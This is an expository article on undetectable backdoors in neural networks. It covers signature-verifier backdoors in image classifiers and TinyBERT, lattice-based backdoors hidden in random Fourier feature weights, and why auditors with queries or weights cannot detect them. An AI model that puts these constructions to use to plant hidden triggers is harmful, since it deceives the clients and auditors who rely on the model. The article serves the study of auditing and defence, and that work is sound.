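# Cryptographic backdoors in neural networks that full access to the weights cannot reveal

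## Delegated training and the definition of an undetectable backdoor

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a planted mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret, called the backdoor key, change the model's output on inputs of their choice. The trigger is whatever activates the mechanism, either a change to the input or a property the input already has. For several years, security researchers treated backdoors as an empirical contest. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which someone published an attack, someone else published a detector that caught it, and neither side could offer a guarantee. Then, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection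 will find, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

The trainer produces the model, and the auditor tries to tell whether it has a backdoor. They are different parties because training is expensive and difficult, so many organisations pay others to do it. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes both clients who lack expertise and clients who lack computing power. Their reason for outsourcing affects how they can audit the model. A client without expertise hands over data and accepts whatever network comes back, while a client who lacks only computing power can specify the architecture and training procedure and then inspect the finished weights.

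### The loan classifier

The running example in the 2022 paper is a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount to decide whether to approve the loan. The bank does not want to rely on Snoogle's claims about accuracy, so it tests the classifier on labelled applications that it kept back from Snoogle. This test takes little effort, and Snoogle would find it hard to cheat.

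Snoogle can build the bank's loan classifier so that a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, gets it approved. It can then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits to change. The bank tests the classifier on ordinary applications. If each has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of matching the secret pattern, a test on a million of them (about 2²⁰) has roughly a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance of including a match.

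*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office whose outsourced fraud screen is right 90 percent of the time. The trainer sells tax evaders a particular spelling of their street address, perhaps "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street", that gets a fraudulent return through. In another variant, which requires no change to the input, the trainer keeps a secret list of favoured people, whose returns always pass, and a list of disfavoured people, whose returns mostly go to a human examiner.

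Besides testing accuracy, the bank can check whether small changes to an application flip the decision, or it can hire an auditor and hand over the weights. Whether these checks help depends on what an auditor with limited time can compute, and the terms for describing this come from cryptography.

### Efficient auditors and hard problems

Cryptographers measure running time and security in terms of a security parameter n, which can be thought of as the length of a key or the size of the model. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. In a proof, an auditor is any efficient algorithm that takes a model and answers "clean" or "backdoored". It can use any method, so a proof about all such auditors also covers detectors that nobody has written yet.

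The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems. The weakest assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. All cryptography in practical use needs at least this assumption, and it is enough to build digital signatures, which one family of backdoors uses. Other backdoors need more specific assumptions, such as the hardness of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers also relies on this lattice assumption.

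The argument that a backdoor is undetectable is a reduction from a problem that researchers believe to be hard, such as deciding whether a batch of vectors came from a plain Gaussian distribution or from one with a hidden pattern. Suppose the backdoor sits in a model's random weights, and some efficient auditor could recognise backdoored models. Then anyone could solve the hard problem by using the vectors as the model's random weights, completing the training as usual, and giving the result to the auditor. Plain vectors yield exactly an honest model and patterned vectors exactly a backdoored one, so identifying the model also identifies which distribution the vectors came from. If the problem is hard, then no such efficient auditor exists.

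Goldwasser and colleagues base this kind of argument on continuous learning with errors, a lattice-related problem in which the hidden pattern is periodic. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, base theirs on sparse PCA detection, in which the hidden pattern is extra variance along an unknown direction with few nonzero entries. Each conclusion depends on its assumption, though an efficient algorithm that refuted the lattice assumption would also break much of modern encryption.

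### Distinguishing advantage

An auditor can be right half the time by tossing a coin, so what counts is the margin over guessing. Choudhary and colleagues set this up as a game. A challenger tosses a fair coin, draws either a clean model or a backdoored one according to the result, and hands it to the auditor, who has to say which it was. The distinguishing advantage is

advantage = | 2 · Pr[the auditor is right] − 1 |,

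which is 0 for guessing and 1 for certainty. An auditor who is right 56 percent of the time has an advantage of 0.12. Because the coin is fair, the same number comes out as a difference between two probabilities,

| Pr[answer "backdoored" on a backdoored model] − Pr[answer "backdoored" on a clean model] |,

and this is the form that appears in the 2022 paper. Two families of distributions, with one pair for each n, are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart.

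A quantity is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. So 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n is not, although both go to zero. The distinction matters when attempts are repeated. LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as Negligible Success Probability* considers an attacker guessing an n-bit key. With n⁴² guesses instead of one, the chance of success is n⁴²/2ⁿ, which still goes to zero. But an auditor with an advantage of 1/n can become fairly sure whether the models are backdoored by pooling results from about n² models that one trainer produced independently.

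Papers on backdoors meet different standards of undetectability. The 2022 definition requires a negligible advantage, while Choudhary and colleagues require only that the advantage vanish as the network grows. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds even against auditors with unlimited computing power, but it allows an advantage of order √(m/n), where n is here the number of inputs to the network's first layer and m is the number of outputs from it. The paper also gives an efficient test that achieves this advantage. With a million inputs and a hundred outputs, the advantage is about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is nearly useless to a bank judging one model, but it might be enough for a repository that screens tens of thousands of models from one source.

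All of these statements describe what happens as n grows. Concrete security instead uses fixed bounds. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who runs for t steps gains an advantage above ε. In an example from George Mason University lecture slides, t = 2¹²⁰ and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, so a machine that had performed 2⁶⁰ operations a second since the big bang would have gained an advantage of less than one part in a trillion. An asymptotic theorem does not by itself give such figures for a model of a given size.

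### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Formally, a backdoor is a pair of efficient algorithms, Backdoor and Activate, and the definition sets them against an honest training algorithm, Train.

- Train draws labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h with outputs +1 and −1 (approve and refuse, say).
- Backdoor draws on the same D and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key bk.
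- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ that lies within a fixed distance γ of x and satisfies h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The condition on Activate must hold for every x in a stated set, which may be the set of all inputs. In the version for models that output a number between −1 and 1, the holder of the key names a target, +1 or −1, and the output on x′ must be within a margin β of it.

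The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every D, the classifiers that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns. The auditor never receives bk. Measuring accuracy on held-out data is an efficient audit, so if Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, or the accuracy test would tell the two apart. A backdoored classifier will therefore pass the bank's accuracy check if an honestly trained one would.

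### What the auditor can see

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient auditor can detect it by only submitting inputs and reading the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if efficient auditors also cannot detect it when given the complete description of the model, including every weight and connection. They also define a weaker notion for auditors who see only averages over the data, such as the expected error. The bank is roughly in this position with its held-out applications. Here "black-box" and "white-box" describe the auditor's access, whereas security papers often use them to describe the attacker's. The trainer has full control over the model in either case.

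White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, since anyone who has the weights can run the model on any input. The converse is false. The backdoor built on digital signatures can leave its signature-checking code in plain view next to the network, where a client who only runs queries will never notice it but someone who reads the weights would. Collins and colleagues stress that, in the white-box case, the computation must contain no branch or test tied to the key, and the complete set of parameters must pass for the product of a clean training run.

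A backdoor may also be non-replicable, which means that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone produce new ones. For example, a customer who has bought several cleaned profiles from Snoogle would get no help from them in setting up a rival service. The formal definition compares two efficient attackers who both hold the backdoored model, one of whom can also request triggered versions of inputs of their choice. Each must produce two nearby inputs that the model classifies differently, and the attacker with examples may not submit a triggered input they received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker with examples, there is one without who does as well, up to a negligible difference. The definition has to be comparative because a model may have weaknesses of its own that anybody can exploit.

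In the 2022 paper, the signature backdoor is non-replicable but only black-box undetectable. The backdoor for random Fourier feature models, which have one hidden layer of random cosine features, is white-box undetectable but replicable from a single example. Its Activate algorithm adds the same vector, the key, to every input, so a customer can recover the key by subtracting their original profile from the altered one.

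### Distributions of models and single files

Undetectability is a relation between two distributions, the models that Train might return and the models that Backdoor might return, and not a property of a single weight file. A trivial program can tell any two particular files apart if it has a weight on which they differ written into it. Where the tampering affects only Gaussian random weights, the honest procedure could in principle have drawn the same weights with a different probability, so the tampering lies in how the dishonest trainer chose them. In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues define backdoors in this broad way, as procedures that adversarially pick one of the many functions with acceptably low error.

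Every theorem of this kind therefore needs a reference distribution, the distribution of clean models that the backdoored ones resemble. When training starts from random weights, Train defines this distribution. A downloaded pretrained network has no obvious reference distribution, so choosing one becomes part of the argument. The theorems also cover only evidence inside the model. An email from Snoogle advertising its cleaning service would reveal the backdoor without contradicting the proof.

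### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

"Finding the backdoor" can mean several things, and a result about one of them may have no bearing on the others.

- Detection is deciding whether a model came from Backdoor or from Train.
- Finding a trigger is producing one input that activates the planted mechanism.
- Reconstruction is producing a rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones.
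- Removal is producing a model, or a way of using the model, in which the backdoor no longer works.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) draws these distinctions and limits its theorem to reconstruction. The survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) divides the field differently, splitting the defence of finished models into detecting a backdoor, predicting which label it forces, and removing or weakening it.

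The signature backdoor shows that an auditor may be able to detect and remove a backdoor without being able to trigger it. If the signature-checking code is in plain view, an auditor who opens the file detects the backdoor immediately. The code also gives the auditor the rule for recognising triggers, and deleting the code removes the backdoor. But the auditor cannot produce a trigger, because that would require forging a signature.

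An auditor cannot feasibly detect the random Fourier feature backdoor, even with access to every weight. Extracting the key from the weights is also infeasible, because an auditor who did so could check the key against the weights and so detect the backdoor. But one triggered input together with its original reveals the key and the whole rule, and such pairs may well come to light after an incident. Collecting triggers is still a poor substitute for reconstructing the rule because, as Kaneko points out, an attacker with a rich enough rule can make a new trigger for each one the defender blocks.

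A backdoor that is provably undetectable can still be removed, at least when the defender knows something about the task the model is supposed to perform. Co-author of the 2022 paper Or Zamir compares removal without detection to handwashing, which gets rid of germs nobody has seen and does no harm if there were none.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Honestly trained classifiers ordinarily have plenty of them, and a triggered input is one too if the model was right about the original. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that planting a backdoor differs because a trainer can do it even where the honest algorithm guarantees a classifier with no adversarial examples, and because exploiting it requires the key, whereas anyone might exploit a natural weakness. The planted changes can also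 be smaller. For inputs with d coordinates, they can be of the order of d to the power ε for some small ε, while natural adversarial changes are of the order of √d. With d = 10,000 and ε = ¼, that is 10 for planted changes and 100 for natural ones. Proof that the trainer ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data does not exclude a backdoor, since the trainer may have tampered with the random numbers.

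The claim about the key needs qualifying. Bogdanov and colleagues measure backdoor strength by comparing what the holder of the key can achieve with the best that any efficient attacker can do without it. A strength above one means that the key gives its holder an advantage. They report that the 2022 backdoor based on continuous learning with errors has a strength below one, so an efficient attacker who has never seen the key can outdo its holder. This seems to weaken the point about size as well, at least for that construction. The theorem still holds, because the 2022 definition of undetectability requires only that the backdoored model look clean, not that the key give its holder an advantage.

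A similar difficulty arises for backdoors that an attacker plants through the training data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that, without assumptions about the structure of the data, such a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

The bank could also test for robustness. In the published conference version of the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues consider a certifier, an efficient algorithm that correctly decides whether any given classifier is free of adversarial examples. Suppose Train always returns robust classifiers and an undetectable backdoor exists for it. The certifier would pass every h and fail every h̃. That is a distinguishing advantage of 1, which contradicts undetectability, so no such certifier exists. A certifier that never passes a fragile classifier but sometimes fails a robust one avoids the contradiction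 only if it fails nearly everything that Train produces. By the same argument, if a sound and efficient certifier passes an honest training method's classifiers with some regularity, then no trainer can hide a backdoor in them from an auditor with the same access as the certifier, provided the backdoor's triggers fall within the certified distance.

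## Signature backdoors that no set of queries can reveal

The first backdoor in the 2022 paper works with any classifier architecture. The trainer builds an honest model, leaves it unchanged, and adds a second component that checks every input for a secret mark. If the mark is present, the added component supplies the answer; otherwise, the honest model's answer passes through. Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a mark that needs no cryptography, then turn to digital signatures because of that mark's weaknesses.

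### The checksum version

A checksum is a short value computed from a longer string, normally to catch copying errors. Here the trainer picks a number n, say 2,048, divides the coordinates of the input into n groups, and draws a random secret string v with one bit for each group. For each group, the added component counts the non-negative coordinates and records 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. The input passes if all n recorded bits match v. When it passes, the model outputs the sign of one coordinate that the trainer chose in advance.

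To trigger the backdoor, the holder of v flips the sign of one coordinate in each group whose parity differs from the corresponding bit of v. For example, a group with signs +, −, +, + has three non-negative entries, so its parity is 1. If the corresponding bit of v is 0, flipping any one sign corrects the parity. At most n + 1 coordinates change, counting the one that sets the answer, and none grows in magnitude. The method suits inputs with far more than n coordinates, such as a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000.

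This is already enough against a client who only runs queries. Each input passes for exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible values of v, so each failed query rules out only one value. The client's chance of finding the right one in q queries is therefore at most q/2ⁿ, regardless of computing power.

The checksum fails once somebody sees more than the model's answers, because checking for the mark takes the same secret as making it. A client who opens the file can read v and make triggers. One of Snoogle's customers who knows how the trainer grouped the coordinates can also make triggers, because the parities of a single cleaned profile are v. Even without the grouping, a large enough collection of triggered inputs reveals the rule.

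### Digital signatures

A digital signature scheme separates those two abilities. It consists of three efficient algorithms:

- Gen creates two matching keys: a secret one for signing, sk, and a public one for checking signatures, vk.
- Sign takes sk and a message and returns a signature.
- Verify takes vk, a message and a purported signature, and accepts or rejects.

Only the holder of sk can make a signature, but anyone with vk can check it. This is how a phone confirms that a software update came from its manufacturer.

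The backdoor requires a strict form of security called strong unforgeability. An attacker receives vk and may request as many signatures as they have time for, on messages of their choice. They win if they produce a message-signature pair that Verify accepts and that they have not already received. A new signature on a message they have already seen signed also counts. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. Results from 1989 and 1990 established that such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

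### The construction

The trainer treats each input as three consecutive parts: a body w, a single bit y, and a block σ as long as a signature. The backdoored model h̃ contains the honest model h and the verification key, and computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts,

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key. To force an answer, Activate writes the wanted answer into y, signs (w, y), and writes the signature into σ. With n-bit signatures, at most n + 1 bits of the input change, and the model returns the answer the key holder chose.

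The trainer's signature has to cover the answer bit y. Otherwise, anyone holding one triggered input could change y, keep the signature, and have a new trigger, as van Harskamp explains in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (2025), a master's thesis with working code.

The input must also have room for a signature. Ed25519, a widely used scheme with short signatures, needs 512 bits. These would be hard to fit into the name, age, income, address and amount on the bank's loan form without making the entries look odd. Images and long documents have plenty of space.

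### Why a successful auditor would be a forger

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure Train has a backdoor of this kind that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The backdoor is undetectable because the backdoored and clean models give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Until an auditor submits such an input, both models give identical replies, so the auditor cannot tell them apart.

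If an efficient auditor had a distinguishing advantage of 0.12, then in at least 12 percent of its runs on the backdoored model, one of its queries would have to contain a valid signature. A forger given only vk could then train an honest model, attach the verifier, run the auditor on the result, and apply Verify to each query. At least 12 percent of the time, one of those queries would contain a forged signature. Strong unforgeability rules this out, so no such auditor exists.

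The argument still holds if the forger shows vk to the auditor. It therefore also proves that even an auditor who reads the whole backdoored model cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the clean one.

Proving non-replicability takes one more step. Suppose an attacker has bought many triggered inputs and then outputs an input and a nearby altered version that the model classifies differently, where the altered version is not one of those purchased. A valid signature on the altered input would be a forgery, so, except with negligible probability, the pair exploits a natural weakness of the honest model. An attacker who has bought nothing can find the same weakness by generating a new pair of keys, putting the new verification key into the model, and running the first attacker on this copy. The second attacker has the new signing key, so it can supply any triggered input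 the first one requests. The resulting pair does not depend on signatures, so it also works on the original model, which means the purchased examples gave the first attacker no advantage.

### Counting queries

Suppose a random input passes the check with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, which is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. An auditor who tries a trillion random inputs finds a trigger with probability about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Even a trillion queries a second since the big bang would raise the probability to only about one in a billion.

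These figures assume blind guessing, and long signatures can make them overstate the scheme's security. The simpler of van Harskamp's two signature backdoors uses 1,024-bit RSA signatures, and the thesis gives the chance that a random input passes as 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. But an auditor who has the verification key can find the signing key by factoring the large number it contains, which takes vastly less work than 2¹⁰²⁴ trials. Against an auditor with the weights, the backdoor is as secure as the signature scheme is against its best known attack.

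Choosing inputs adaptively, for example by starting from a suspicious application and changing it step by step, does not help an auditor who can only query, because such a search needs some sign of progress and the verifier provides none. A signature with one wrong bit fails just as a random string does, and in both cases the model returns the honest model's answer. A query-only auditor also has less to work with than the forger in the definition of unforgeability, who has the verification key and a supply of genuine signatures and still cannot produce a new one.

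### Inputs that are not bits

There is a gap between this proof and a neural network, since cryptography works on bits and networks accept real numbers. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, examined what happens when someone feeds fractions or large numbers to a cryptographic circuit built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Shamir, in a talk also called *Deep Neural Cryptography*, illustrated the danger with a circuit that recognises a single secret bit pattern. For the pattern 101, the circuit is

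ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1),

which equals 1 on the input 101 and 0 on the other seven bit strings. Someone limited to bits can do little except try them all. Someone who can submit real numbers starts at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and adds 3 to one coordinate at a time. The outputs are 2.5, 0 and 2.5, and the positive ones mark the 1s. Three queries reveal the pattern. For a 128-bit pattern the same method takes 128 queries, where bit strings alone would require on the order of 2¹²⁸.

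Shamir remarked that the 2022 proof is technically correct but allows only zeros and ones as inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch an extension to real inputs in which each coordinate's sign encodes a bit. Hard threshold units respond only to the sign, so intermediate values carry no extra information. ReLU units are continuous, so they need added protection. Without it, they could give a clever auditor the evidence of progress that the signature scheme is meant to withhold.

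Gerault and colleagues add units that, in Shamir's account, push every coordinate below 0.33 to 0 and every coordinate above 0.66 to 1, and force the output to zero if any coordinate lies in between. Anyone who then finds real numbers that the verifier accepts can convert them into a valid signature made of bits, so forging is as hard as it is with bits alone. The construction adds a fixed number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs.

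That guarantee holds for exact real numbers, but computers round. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, attacked a protected network for AES, the standard encryption cipher, by using an input value that the protective step fails to round to a bit. They recovered the first round key in 128 queries, and the weakness appeared in all four common number formats they tried. Limiting every input to the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step stops this attack, but whether the whole construction is secure in finite precision remains an open question. The attack does not carry over directly to a signature verifier, because it extracts a secret key and a verifier contains no secret. But it shows that the theorem protects a ReLU verifier only to the extent that the computer's arithmetic matches exact arithmetic. A trainer can avoid the issue by extracting the bits with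 ordinary code before passing them to any neural network.

### A signature backdoor in image classifiers

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) used this approach in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, placing a signature verifier beside ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. To trigger the backdoor, an attacker writes a message and its signature into the least significant bits of the pixel values at fixed positions, which changes each value by at most one step out of 255. The message contains the image's true class and text the attacker chooses. The system extracts these bits from every image and runs the verifier. If the signature is valid, the system rearranges the network's scores so that a wrong class gets the highest score.

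On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, valid triggers reduced the network's accuracy from 92.26 to 0.80 percent. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they reduced it from 80.11 to 1.03 percent. When Ngo and colleagues embedded the message and signature in the wrong place, accuracy stayed at the clean level (92.29 and 80.11 percent), and they report that a single wrong pixel stops the trigger. The unchanged accuracy is expected, because the verifier does not alter the network. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows that a signature fits invisibly into an ordinary picture. Ed25519's 512 bits fit among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The 2,420-byte signatures of Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, fit only in the larger ImageNet pictures. The attack also assumes that the raw pixels reach the system, since rescaling or recompressing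 an image would scramble its lowest bits.

Slow responses could expose the backdoor. Extracting a Dilithium2 signature and message from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying a picture with ResNet-18. The proof of black-box undetectability covers only the network's answers, so a client who knows how fast ResNet-18 should run could become suspicious without opening the file. The relative delay is smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect that running the extraction in parallel would reduce it further.

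### What an auditor gains from the weights

An auditor who has the complete system can look for the verifier directly instead of querying. In van Harskamp's simpler version, which attaches an RSA check to the small language model TinyBERT, the check is a separate function that anyone reading the model's structure can easily see. Collins and colleagues argue more generally that a trainer can plant such an arbitrary rule undetected only because nobody examines the internals.

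The trainer can make the verifier less conspicuous. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to verify certain lattice-based signatures in a network only four layers deep, so attaching it to a deeper model adds no depth. They do not prove that this hides anything. In a second version, van Harskamp builds both the signature check and the hash function, which condenses the message before signing, mainly from matrix operations and lookup tables. Van Harskamp judges this version hard to spot, but it raised the running time on a test batch from 0.49 to 3.24 seconds, of which the hash network took 2.22 seconds.

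The disguise also weakens security somewhat. The hash network comes from an earlier design in which van Harskamp found input values that collapse to zero and make collisions easy to construct. Two messages that collide have the same hash, and therefore the same valid signature, so anyone with one triggered input could make another. The thesis excludes these values, and testing suggested that this works, but such testing is weaker evidence than the years of scrutiny behind a standard hash function. An auditor also has something concrete to find unless the trainer obfuscates the whole circuit.

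Producing a trigger would require forging a signature, so the auditor cannot show the bank even one application that the planted mechanism would wrongly approve. The auditor can still demonstrate the mechanism with the substitution used in the non-replicability proof. They put their own verification key into a copy of the model, sign an application with the matching signing key, and check that the answer changes. The bank should then delete the verifier rather than rely on further training, which usually leaves it intact.

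This is the clearest case in which access to the weights is more useful than queries. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued on practical grounds that query-only methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, and compared such audits to evaluating software without reading its source code. They noted that, as far as the public knew, outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied mainly on queries. The signature backdoor provably cannot be found by any feasible set of queries.

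"The weights" has to mean everything that runs between input and answer. In the image classifier above, the backdoor is in the code surrounding the network. The ResNet-18 weights are clean, so an auditor who received only those would correctly find nothing wrong. To find the backdoor, an auditor would need the source code, which Casper and colleagues class as a separate kind of access. A bank that takes only the network's weights from Snoogle and runs them in its own software does not get this backdoor.

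### Watermarks and authentication

A model's legitimate owner can also use signature checks to defend it. Goldwasser and colleagues cite earlier work by Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who built classifiers that check their inputs for a valid signature. Adversarial examples for these classifiers exist, but no efficient attacker can find them.

Ngo and colleagues propose a watermark that lets a model's owner prove that a suspicious service is running a stolen copy. They took 100 images of handwritten digits, gave each a label derived from a secret key, and signed them. A third-party auditor who submits the images with valid signatures gets the assigned label every time. With invalid signatures, the labels matched 14 percent of the time on the CIFAR-10 model and never on the ImageNet model. The researchers could also trace a leaked copy to one of 100 simulated customers by assigning each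 customer different labels. The leaked copy's outputs always matched the right customer's labels, and matched any other customer's at most 23 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 2 percent on ImageNet.

For authentication they reverse the rule, so that the network gives its real answers only to a user with a valid key. With a wrong key, accuracy was 9.91 percent on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 percent on ImageNet, about the same as random guessing. In their design the user gives the signing key to the system, which signs on the user's behalf. Normally the user would sign locally and keep the key private.

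The watermark survives any retraining of the classifier because it is outside the classifier. It does not prevent someone from training an imitation on the model's answers. Ngo and colleagues suggest countering this with query limits or the authentication scheme. A more basic problem is that their guarantees assume an adversary who can only query the model, but in their watermarking scenario the thief obtains it through malware or an insider. A thief who copies the whole system that way can find the verifier and delete it, as the bank's auditor could.

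## Backdoors in random Fourier feature models

An auditor who reads the whole system can find a signature backdoor, because it adds a verifier that no honest model contains. In the 2022 paper's second construction, the trainer runs the honest algorithm on the honest data and changes only how it draws some of the random numbers, so the model has no added components. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this backdoor is white-box undetectable under a standard assumption about lattices.

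### Random Fourier features

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and outputs its sign. It is easy to train, but it can only separate two classes with a flat boundary. Kernel methods produce curved boundaries by measuring how similar each input is to the training examples, which takes a lot of computation when there are many examples. In 2007 Rahimi and Recht proposed approximating kernel methods with less computation by passing each input through a layer of random cosine functions and training a linear classifier on the results.

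For inputs with D coordinates, the algorithm draws m random vectors g₁, …, g_m, whose entries are independent standard Gaussians, and m random phases b₁, …, b_m between 0 and 1. The i-th feature of an input x is

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The classifier is

h(x) = sgn(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))).

Training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The gᵢ and bᵢ stay exactly as the algorithm drew them.

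This gives a dishonest trainer a good place to hide a backdoor. The gᵢ should look like noise whatever the training data were, so an auditor cannot check them against the data and can only check whether they are Gaussian noise.

### Learning with errors and Gaussian pancakes

The hidden pattern comes from the learning with errors (LWE) problem, which Regev introduced in 2005. Someone picks a secret vector s of whole numbers and publishes pairs consisting of a random vector a and the value ⟨a, s⟩ + e, reduced modulo a number q, where e is a small random error. With q = 17 and s = (3, 5), the vector a = (4, 7) gives 12 + 35 = 47, which leaves remainder 13, and an error of 1 makes the published value 14. The task is to find s, or to tell such pairs from pairs whose second entry is random.

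Without the errors, anyone could find s by Gaussian elimination. But elimination adds equations together, so the errors accumulate until they hide s. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for LWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems on every lattice, including the hardest ones.

Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced the continuous version, CLWE, in 2021. The public vectors y are now Gaussian, the secret s is a direction in d-dimensional space, and the second entry is

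z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The factor γ is at least 2√d, and e is a small Gaussian error. The task is to tell these pairs from pairs in which z is uniformly random between 0 and 1.

If we keep only the vectors y whose z lies close to one fixed value, and discard z, the remaining vectors all have nearly the same fractional part of γ⟨y, s⟩. They therefore lie in thin parallel slabs, 1/γ apart and perpendicular to s. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The slabs are obvious when seen edge-on, but the vectors look like an ordinary round cloud from nearly any other angle. The backdoor uses the version in which the fractional part is one half.

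### How the key flips the classification

The backdoor key is bk = γs, the secret direction s scaled by γ. The dishonest trainer draws every gᵢ from the pancake distribution for this key, so every ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, −2.5 or 4.5. The trainer then trains the output weights as usual. The key holder triggers the backdoor by adding bk to the input.

If a feature has ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ = 3.20, the three full turns don't affect the cosine. The remaining 0.20 of a turn is 72°, so the feature equals cos 72° = 0.309. If ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ = 0.5, adding the key to x raises 3.20 to 3.70. The remaining 0.70 of a turn is 252°, so the feature becomes cos 252° = −0.309. A shift of 4.5 would have the same effect, because the four extra turns don't change the cosine.

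Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and a refused loan application becomes an approved one. This holds for any values of the wᵢ, so the bank could discard Snoogle's output weights and train new ones on its own data, and the backdoor would still work as long as the bank kept the gᵢ. The classifier in the theorem has no constant term added to the sum. If it had one, the constant would not change sign, and inputs whose weighted sum is smaller in magnitude than the constant would keep their classification.

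The shifts are not exactly half-integers. If a shift is 0.501 instead of 0.5, the feature in the example becomes −0.303. If τ is the largest such deviation and the output weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the deviations together can change the sum by at most a constant times √m · τ. The classification flips whenever this change is smaller than the size of the original sum.

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the sum never falls below some fixed inverse power of m, and they choose τ small enough for this bound. They note that standard ways of finding adversarial examples would work for inputs nearer the boundary. Collins and colleagues found that the 2022 proof does not fully justify its rule for choosing τ, because the right choice also depends on how fast m grows relative to the key. Choosing a smaller τ fixes this without affecting the rest of the argument.

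In the basic construction, the key changes every coordinate of the input. To make the trigger smaller, the trainer picks d of the D coordinates at random, uses d-dimensional pancakes there, and fills the rest of each gᵢ with plain Gaussian numbers. The key then has d nonzero entries and a length of 2√d. The theorem holds when d is any fixed root of D. If D = 10,000 and d is its fourth root, the trigger changes ten coordinates and has a length of about 6.3.

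This saving also makes the backdoor less secure, because the auditor's problem shrinks to d dimensions too, and lattice problems in ten dimensions are easy to solve. The theorem guarantees security only as D grows. A hidden problem of 500 dimensions, for example, would require at least 500 numerical entries on the bank's application form, which has only five fields, not all of them numerical.

### Why reading the weights does not help

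The proof of white-box undetectability starts from the assumption that at least one of two lattice problems has no efficient quantum algorithm that works on all lattices. The first problem is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is shorter than a given length or longer than that length by a large factor. The second is to find a full set of linearly independent lattice vectors that are close to the shortest possible.

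The rest is a reduction. Someone with a batch of d-dimensional vectors, either plain Gaussian or pancakes, could use an auditor with an advantage of 0.12 to find out which they were:

1. Spread each vector over d randomly chosen coordinates out of D, and fill the remaining coordinates with fresh Gaussian numbers. Plain vectors stay plain, and pancakes become sparse pancakes.
2. Use the resulting vectors as the gᵢ, draw the phases, and train the output weights on the data with the honest algorithm.
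3. Give the finished model to the auditor and repeat its verdict.

Plain vectors produce an honest model and pancake vectors produce a backdoored one, so the procedure distinguishes the two kinds of vectors with the same advantage of 0.12.

Bruna and co-authors had shown that separating them is at least as hard as solving the lattice problems with a quantum algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues adapt that proof so that the fractional part is one half instead of zero. An efficient auditor would therefore contradict the assumption that the lattice problems are hard. As Collins and colleagues recount, later work by Vafa, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues reduced ordinary LWE to CLWE directly, so it is also enough to assume that lattice problems are hard for classical computers.

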